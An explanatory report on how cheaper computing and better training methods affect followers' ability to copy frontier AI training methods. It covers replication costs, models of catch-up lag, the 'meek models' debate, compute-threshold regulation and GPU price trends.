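# Falling computing costs and the imitation of frontier AI training methods

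## What copying a training method requires, and where computing power comes in

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of many numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts in small steps until the model does well on a large set of examples. The training method includes the design of the network, the choice and order of the data, the rule for changing the parameters, and any later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. Leading laboratories improve their models partly by spending more on computing and partly by finding better methods. This section examines what stops others from copying a better method once one laboratory has found it.

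Copying a training method requires computing power, among other things. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and few organisations can afford that. But a dollar buys more computing than it did ten years ago, and a given result takes less computing to reach. How much these changes help an imitator depends on what they want to copy.

### The method, the performance and the lead

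Anyone who knows a training method can try it on a small model, and such trials can cost almost nothing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student can therefore check whether a new network design helps at that size, but the result may not hold at a million times that size. If a method is scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage grows with the amount of computing, a small trial may show little benefit, and a follower may drop it even though it works well for the leader.

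Matching the performance a leader got from a method takes a full training run. The best-documented early case is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, traces who caught up and when. DeepMind had a better model after seven months. The first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. By then, matching GPT-3 took a much cheaper training run. The study estimates that OpenAI's run cost about $12 million and Meta's about $1.7 million.

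The frontier, the highest performance anyone has reached at a given date, keeps moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and finds that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a follower takes two years to match today's best model, the leaders will by then be spending about twelve times as much on the next one. People who talk about "catching up" often confuse matching an earlier level of performance with reaching the current frontier. Reproducing an old model cheaply is weak evidence of who can afford to lead.

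### Barriers other than computing

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to copying a training method, and it has grown. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also reports that leading companies are publishing fewer papers on their improvements, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the secrecy to commercial interests.

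Knowledge of training methods spreads even when laboratories try to keep it secret. Much of it is tacit, such as which settings keep a large run stable or where to look when one fails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information but do not stop researchers from taking this sort of expertise with them when they change jobs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list further channels. Followers hear rumours, study how a released model behaves, train their own models on its outputs (distillation), or learn only that something is possible and concentrate their efforts there.

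That knowledge alone can matter a great deal. In the GPT-3 case, according to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they were held back because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Followers with less money mostly lacked chips. Across all the cases, the study ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle and expertise as the second.

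Data cost far less than computing. The study estimates that producing GPT-3's raw training text would cost about $660,000, and that a typical project of this kind spent about 31 times as much on computing. Staff cost more than data, but computing still cost roughly 16 times the wage bill, though that figure leaves out benefits and the cost of recruiting skilled enough people. Both ratios come from a time when most of the relevant ideas were public and the text could be collected from the web. They are weaker evidence about a method that a company has kept secret, or one that depends on specialised data held by a single firm.

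A larger computing budget can also make up for less skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that a developer with about $2 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 in 2022 only with talent and hardware that the top three to seven laboratories possessed. With $10 million or so, about four people with two years' collective experience of training fairly large models would be enough, because they could afford failed runs and less efficient ones. Cheaper computing therefore reduces the skill required, which makes it hard to say exactly how much of the difficulty comes from computing costs and how much from skill.

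The hardware barrier is how much harder it is to imitate a training method because computing power is expensive or scarce. It doesn't include difficulties caused by missing knowledge, data or staff.

### From operations to dollars

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, gives two ways to find the total. The first method uses the model's design. It counts two operations for each connection in the network, then multiplies by three to allow for the backward pass that works out the corrections, by the number of training examples, and by the number of passes through them. The second method uses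 the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, by each chip's peak speed, and by the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve.

The chips are mostly GPUs, graphics processing units, and the market prices them by the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour. Denain and Wu turn operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per GPU-hour

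A training run of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the 10²⁵ mark, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the number format common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu adopt for the main phase of training, each chip completes about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run then takes about 936,000 GPU-hours, or 39 days on a thousand chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals in mid-October 2026. At its price of $2.74 an hour, renting the chips for the run costs about $2.6 million.

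The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation and rental price. At 15% utilisation and the median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour that EconoTimes also reports, the same run costs $6.6 million. At 35% utilisation and the $1.70 an hour charged on one-year contracts in October 2025, it costs $1.4 million. Both cases involve the same number of operations, and about half of the almost fivefold difference in cost comes from how well the engineers keep the chips busy.

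Epoch AI estimated that one frontier OpenAI run in 2024 already used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give about 86 million GPU-hours, more than ninety times as many as in the example.

A developer can rent chips or own them. An owner pays up front, and each training run then uses electricity and part of the chips' working life. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which Pilz and colleagues think probably gives their internal teams lower costs and earlier access. Smaller followers tend to rent. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax did all its research computing on cloud services up to its stock market listing in January 2026, and Z.ai relied mainly on outside suppliers.

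*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market by length of contract. Short rentals, under three months, are largely leftover capacity. Smaller laboratories mostly sign for one to three years, while big ones reserve clusters of tens of thousands of chips for four or five. In early 2026 short rentals sold out, and half the providers the firm asked for as few as 64 H100-generation chips had none to offer. A follower with enough money could still fail to get the machines, so the hardware barrier includes scarcity as well as price. Conditions change quickly, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

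### Two declines that multiply

The cost of reaching a given performance is a product of two numbers:

cost of a result = operations per result × dollars per operation

Dollars per operation and operations per result can fall independently. Dollars per operation fall when hardware price-performance improves, either because chips get faster for their price or because suppliers charge less for them. Operations per result fall when algorithmic efficiency improves, which means a better method reaches the same score with less arithmetic.

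*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing and a given result takes about a third as much computing to achieve. Together, these changes cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of 3.9 a year, or about 15 over two years, so a $10 million run would come down to about $660,000. Most of that reduction comes from better training methods. In the paper's example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024, and none of that drop comes from better hardware because the chip is the same in both years.

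Better chips and better training methods can each lower the cost of replicating a model such as GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, the chips Meta used for its GPT-3 replication were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used two years earlier, which lowered the cost per operation. Applying 2022 research on the best balance between model size and quantity of data would have cut the computing needed for an equivalent model to about a third, whatever chips were used.

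*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), by two OpenAI researchers, found that the number of operations needed to match the performance of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019 as designs improved. People often cite the paper as evidence that hardware has made AI cheaper, but its count does not include chip prices. For comparison, the paper gives the gain expected from Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every two years, as 11-fold over the same seven years. That figure is calculated from the doubling rule, not from what anyone paid. In a footnote to its summary of the work, OpenAI says that the actual trend in dollars per operation had recently slowed.

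Hernandez and Brown counted operations because a price in dollars combines several factors. Their example is DawnBench, a public contest in training an image classifier cheaply. Within a year of the contest's announcement, entrants cut the cost of reaching the target accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Moore's law accounts for at most a factor of 1.4 in a year. The rest had to come from better methods, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips, but the dollar figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

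When both declines continue, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

### What a follower has to pay for

Most cost figures, including the conversion above and the counts by Hernandez and Brown, describe the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers experiment before that run, with trials at various sizes, failed runs, and models that are never released. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs used a minority of research computing. Rethink Priorities estimated the total cost of GPT-3 at $49 million, including $12 million for the final run, and the total cost of Meta's replication at $6 million, including $1.7 million for the final run.

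Knowledge and computing substitute for each other most directly here. A leader has to pay for the ideas that did not work, while a follower who learns which one did can skip many of them. EfficientNet, the most efficient design in Hernandez and Brown's record, came partly from an automated search through possible network designs. A figure for the final training run leaves out the cost of such a search, so it understates what the leader spent. If the design is published, the figure is much closer to what a follower would spend to train it.

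Running a trained model, known as inference, also costs money. OpenAI observed that inference dominates total costs for successful products, since a developer trains once but pays for computing with every use. Rethink Priorities reached a seemingly opposite result for models like GPT-3, estimating that the largest viable deployment would cost about 20% as much as development. The two findings are compatible because the cost of inference depends on how many people use the model. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM, an openly available model of GPT-3's size, cost about $240 in computing. A follower therefore has to budget for inference if it wants to compete for the leader's customers, but can nearly ignore it if it wants the capability only for private use.

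Reinforcement learning also requires running the model during training, because the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for its attempts. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for this stage than for ordinary training, so a follower copying a method that relies on reinforcement learning would pay more per operation.

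## Models of who gains when computing gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps both the follower who wants to copy a result and the leader who wants to surpass it. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models to work out who gains more. In all of these models, old results spread to developers with less money. Whether the leader stays ahead depends on how one measures the lead, and on whether everyone can use the same improvements.

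### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues start with a developer who has i dollars to spend on computing. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, converts the money into a budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p, provided the developer has enough data:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first expression inside the second gives performance as a function of money:

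p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which researchers can measure directly (for example, by how well it predicts text it has not seen), from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance tends to rise smoothly as computing increases, while a capability can appear abruptly.

Both functions improve over time. At the October 2026 rental prices used earlier, $2.6 million buys 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that a year later a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, and better methods have cut the operations needed for any given result to a third. The combined gain is 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5. This gain has two effects. The model that cost $2.6 million would then cost about $580,000 (the access effect), and a developer who spent $2.6 million again would get a model that would have cost $11.6 million the year before (the performance effect).

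In the basic model, all developers have the same f_h and f_a, and both functions rise with their inputs. At any given time, a developer that spends more therefore gets more performance, however cheap computing becomes. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, whose budgets never change. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach the performance level that a new capability requires. The company reaches it later, and the individual later still. By then the large investor's performance is higher still. Until the company reaches the required level, the large investor may have the market for that capability to itself.

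### What can shrink or widen the lead

A performance ceiling removes the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would barely improve them now. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect keeps helping others catch up. The ceiling can be practical rather than technical. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands does not get more useful when its model learns rare words.

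Even if performance reaches a ceiling, the leader may keep its customers because it has built the model into products that are hard to leave, or because it used early profits to reach a scale at which each user costs less to serve. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects. They also point to contests where only relative performance matters, such as algorithmic trading or litigation, in which a tiny lead can be worth a great deal.

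Growing budgets widen the lead. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from large developers. Proprietary methods also widen the lead, because they give the leader a better f_a than the follower and so more performance from the same number of operations. Access to existing AI systems can narrow the lead, but the model covers only developers who train their own. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a company can also pay to use a leader's model or download an open-weight one.

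The model's curves illustrate an argument, and their slopes are not estimates. The model therefore gives the order in which developers reach a capability, but not how many years apart they reach it.

### How long a follower has to wait

A short calculation can supply the years. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a leader reaches some level of performance when it is spending R times as much on training as a follower. From then on, the cost of that level falls by a factor of g each year, and the follower's budget grows s-fold each year. After T years the cost has fallen by a factor of gᵀ and the budget has grown by sᵀ, so the follower can afford the result when gᵀ × sᵀ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

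lag = ln R / (ln g + ln s)

The table uses the gains assumed above, a factor of 3 from methods and 1.49 from hardware. Its last column assumes that only hardware improves.

| Leader's spending relative to the follower's | Follower's budget constant (s = 1) | Follower's budget doubles yearly (s = 2) | Hardware gains only (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 100 times | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 11.5 years |

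Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the spending gap, R, multiplying R by ten adds only a year and a half. Cheaper computing in the strict sense, more operations per dollar, accounts for about a quarter of the follower's catch-up speed. With better methods alone, a follower spending a tenth as much as the leader would lag by 2.1 years, and cheaper chips reduce that to 1.5 years.

These figures hold only if the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. If new methods reach the follower d years late while chip prices fall for everyone, the numerator becomes ln R + d ln 3. At a tenfold spending gap, a one-year delay lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to 2.3. The last column applies to a follower that never learns the new methods.

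Developers with less money can also have private methods. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. (A base model has been through only the first and largest stage of training, on predicting text.) The run cost about $0.5 million. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fiftyfold saving equals more than three and a half years of progress. The base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not public, so Magic could compare itself only with open-weight models, and the result does not show where it stands relative to the frontier.

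### Meek models and diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a leader that keeps raising its budget will eventually lose most of its advantage over "meek" models, which developers train on a small, fixed budget. This contradicts the reasoning so far, which implies that the leader should pull steadily further ahead.

They measure performance by loss, a penalty for poor predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better. Their formula comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to show how loss falls as training compute C increases:

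L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so each reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Two developers begin with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The meek developer spends $1,000 on every later model as well. The frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, a rate the paper derives from the growth of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra operations, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. Putting these values into the formula gives:

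| Years since equal budgets | Cost of the frontier run | Meek loss | Frontier loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

At first both models are far above the floor, and the frontier model's loss falls faster, so the gap widens. After a few years the frontier model has little left to gain. The meek model still has some way to fall, and shared improvements keep lowering its loss. Writing g_h, g_a and g_i for the yearly growth factors of hardware, methods and frontier investment, and α for the exponent 0.155, the gap is widest after

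[1 / (α ln g_i)] × ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)]

years, which comes to about 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues count from the date when the small budget was last enough for a leading model. For $1,000 that was 2017. For GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the gap would have peaked in the early to middle 2020s. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years, so the dates are much less secure than the shape of the curve.

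The meek developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. When the gap is widest, the meek model matches the frontier model from 1.6 years earlier. In year ten, it matches the frontier model from 4.8 years earlier. The lag has tripled while the difference in loss has more than halved, because those 4.8 years of frontier progress reduced loss so little.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in released models and found mixed results. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have converged quickly with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. But that comparison covers models that are cheap to run, including small ones that benefited from a leader's spending through distillation. To compare training budgets, they had to use parameter count as a rough proxy, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing.

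### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in usefulness

The convergence argument would matter little if a tiny difference in loss could separate a useful model from a useless one. To address this, Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, an older exam-style test, and find that the gap in scores also opens and then closes. The leader keeps its advantage for longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. But the researchers concede that average loss can fail to reflect important skills. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model can learn the rules of arithmetic with hardly any effect on its average loss.

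OpenAI has since published figures that make the objection much stronger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a common yardstick for developers and reports the losses of OpenAI's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not on the same scale as the table above. Still, a drop of 0.15 took OpenAI from a model that could hold a good conversation to one that could do new mathematics, and a follower 0.15 behind would have had only the first when OpenAI had the second.

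Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after the text-prediction stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for such training, in which a model no longer imitates a fixed body of human text.

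*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures of performance show the gap closing. Three of the MIT researchers behind the original argument wrote it a year later with two colleagues. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between the frontier developer and the fixed-budget developer eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek provided more computing never lowers the score, since both developers approach the same maximum. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. Most unbounded measures that people care about grow faster, so they are mighty.

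The same skill can be meek on one measure and mighty on another. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model fails each step with probability ε, and the user wants it to finish the whole task with probability q. The longest task it can manage is about

n = −ln q / ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows tasks ten times as long. Halving the error takes about 90 times the computing under the Chinchilla laws, but a developer whose budget grows exponentially can keep reducing it.

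Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete half the time. They assume that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, with both starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. After five years, their formulas give a horizon of 37 hours for the frontier model and 2.6 hours for the fixed-budget model. The frontier model completes 96% of one-hour tasks, and the fixed-budget model completes 69%. After ten years, both complete nearly all one-hour tasks (99.97% and 97%), but their horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours. The paper presents these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

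So the objection defeats the general claim that meek models inherit the earth, but not the claim about tasks with a fixed standard. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a supercomputer, though someone who wants to beat other chess programs may. Similarly, a follower copying a training method to do a known job gains nothing from more computing power once its model can do that job, but one hoping to outperform the leader's current model may still benefit.

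Recent data also cast doubt on the assumption of diminishing returns. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under the constant growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the frontier developer's loss should fall more slowly every year. The acceleration is consistent with the scaling law, because much faster growth in computing or better methods could produce it. But it means that the growth rates of the 2010s cannot be used to predict when the gap will close. If the acceleration comes from methods that OpenAI keeps secret, the gap may be widening again.

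### Whether cheaper training makes leaders spend more

The models so far take the budgets of followers and leaders as given, but falling costs may change what leaders spend. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computing used for comparable models. When it released V3 and R1, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Others cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource such as coal more efficiently leads people to consume more of it.

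Epoch AI argued in response that spending would rise, but rejected the analogy with energy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, and no economic law makes AI behave like energy in either direction. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily buyers switch to AI from other things, such as human labour, when AI gets cheaper. As the price falls, AI's share of total spending grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. For instance, if the price halves and people use three times as much, spending on AI rises by half.

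As general computing got cheaper, spending on it first rose and then fell as a share of American GDP. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% as more people already owned the devices they needed. AI is still in the first phase. Spending on computing for AI has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even as better methods steadily cut the number of operations needed for each result.

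Epoch AI argues that cheaper AI services attract customers who would otherwise pay for something else, and that better methods make large training runs more rewarding because the same money buys a better model. The second point applies to methods that still work at the largest scale, which Epoch AI expects to include the main innovations in DeepSeek V3. Distillation, by contrast, mostly lets developers match capabilities that others have already reached.

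The thousandfold rise shows that spending grew despite efficiency gains, but not that the gains caused the growth, since investors might have paid for larger runs anyway. Epoch AI accepts that spending would fall if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot and everyone already had one, so its forecast depends on AI becoming able to replace much more human labour. That looks more likely now than when the essay appeared, because AI agents have taken on longer and more varied work.

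For a follower, rising budgets at the top can outweigh falling costs. Suppose a leader outspends a follower tenfold and raises its budget 3.5-fold a year, the historical growth in development costs given earlier, while the follower's budget stays the same. A year later R is 35, and by the lag formula the follower needs 2.4 years to match the leader's newest result, instead of 1.5. Each further year adds about ten months to the lag. The follower can prevent this only if its budget grows as fast as the leader's. Some followers evidently raise their budgets at a similar pace or find cheaper routes such as distillation, since Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive ones within a year. With a constant budget and the gains assumed above, a follower could match a leader that quickly only if the leader had outspent it by less than 4.5 times.

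### What the models imply for compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. Such a rule covers the developers who reach new capabilities first, as long as computing is their main advantage. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the largest spenders encounter most dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing them addresses the worst risks for a time. Developers below the threshold later gain the same capabilities through the access effect.

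Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how this would affect a much stricter regime, in which governments would ban training above a threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end, and in less than seven months at the high end. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster.

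Falling chip prices do not affect that calculation, because the threshold counts operations rather than dollars, but they do make evasion cheaper. At the October 2026 rental price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $26 million. With hardware gains of 49% a year, the price would be under $12 million two years later, even if training methods did not improve. A government that controlled the supply of chips could slow this trend, but the number of operations needed for a given result would still fall. Barnett's regime therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Compliance with that restriction is harder to verify than a count of chips, and would become harder still if AI systems did the research.

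How long a threshold remains useful also depends on the kind of danger. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms need only a fixed level of skill, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Limits on computing delay the spread of such capabilities but don't prevent it. Other harms depend on the contest between attackers and defenders, where a lasting advantage in computing could still protect people if the defenders hold it. Gundlach and colleagues call the interval before capabilities spread a "governance window", in which a few trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safeguards. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to predict when that interval will end, so governments should start tracking chips and building monitoring tools early.

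A regulator could instead set limits on loss, which would automatically account for better methods. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a much better basis than computing alone for pacing AI development, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised two objections to limits on this first stage of training. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 as the same model.

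## What price records show about a dollar of computing

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated that rate by combining estimates of chip sales with chip prices for every quarter from 2023 to 2025. The rate applies to companies that buy new chips, but many followers rent chips instead, and rental prices rose in 2026.

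### Performance per dollar of the chips companies bought

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold by the total their buyers paid:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed of each chip × units sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds in different formats comparable. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second. Chips that account for more of a quarter's spending count more toward that quarter's average.

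Average performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and found growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because most of the increase came between late 2024 and autumn 2025.

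Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending. Existing chips hardly got cheaper. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and even after adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought only 25% more performance by the end of that period. A developer therefore gets the 49% only by moving to new chips when they arrive.

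Twelve quarters with one change of generation are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times as much computing per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49% a year. Older estimates were lower. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. The two-year doubling of Moore's law amounts to 41% a year.

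The series uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs never reach. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is faster than the GB200 mainly on 4-bit numbers, so its score overstates the gain for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers. The prices cover the chip module but not the rest of the server. Every chip except the H100 and H200 keeps one price throughout, so the series misses later discounts and surcharges. It ends in 2025 because Epoch AI does not yet have complete sales estimates for 2026, so it would not show a rise in server prices that year.

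### Differences between buyers

An average also doesn't show how much more computing some buyers get per dollar than others. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for the last quarter in which it recorded sales of each chip, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's cost of procurement |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Amazon's cost of procurement |
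| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price to customers |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price to customers |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | Sale price to customers |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | Sale price to customers |

Google's chip looks two and a half times as good a buy as the GB300 partly because the two prices cover different things. Nvidia sells its chips, so its prices include its own high profit margin. Google designs chips mainly for its own use and pays manufacturing partners to produce them, so Epoch AI counts only the production cost and the partners' smaller margin. An outside developer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin. If that doubled the price, the TPU's score would fall to about 2.9, not far above the GB300's.

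Google itself, though, does pay the low cost. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly to other companies, and those prices will show how much of the cost advantage outside buyers can get.

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made to comply with American limits on exports to China, is at the other end of the range. A dollar spent on H20s buys about a seventh of the peak performance that it buys in GB300s. Performance per dollar rises by 49% a year on average, so a gap of that size takes about five years to close. Buyers nevertheless spent about $18 billion on H20s between early 2024 and autumn 2025, and the average trend is a poor guide to what their money bought.

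Renters' costs also vary, especially with contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analyst newsletter that draws on company disclosures, compares contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre power. Contracts of three to six months at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, bring in about $40 million, while five-year contracts at several providers bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

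SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s. If the sites hold those chips, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year contracts cost between $2.30 and $4.45. The conversion is rough because sites differ in their equipment, and some of the long contracts may date from when rents were lower. A long commitment also does not guarantee a discount. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported price data showing that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure chips for the future.

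### Rents before and during 2026

The longest public record of H100 rents follows the same pattern as chip prices until late 2025. SemiAnalysis publishes it alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and each range covers the middle half of the prices the firm surveyed. A one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025.

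The midpoint rent rose to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of 38% in five months, although most of the market had expected rents to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. The training run of 10²⁴ operations from the first section would have cost $1.6 million at the October price and $2.2 million at the March price, compared with $2.9 million at the midpoint for early 2023.

Other records show that rents for newer chips rose too. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the price-data firm Silicon Data says that on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen by 15% to 20% since January, after falling in 2025. The venture investor Tunguz reports a steeper rise for the B200 on an index from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

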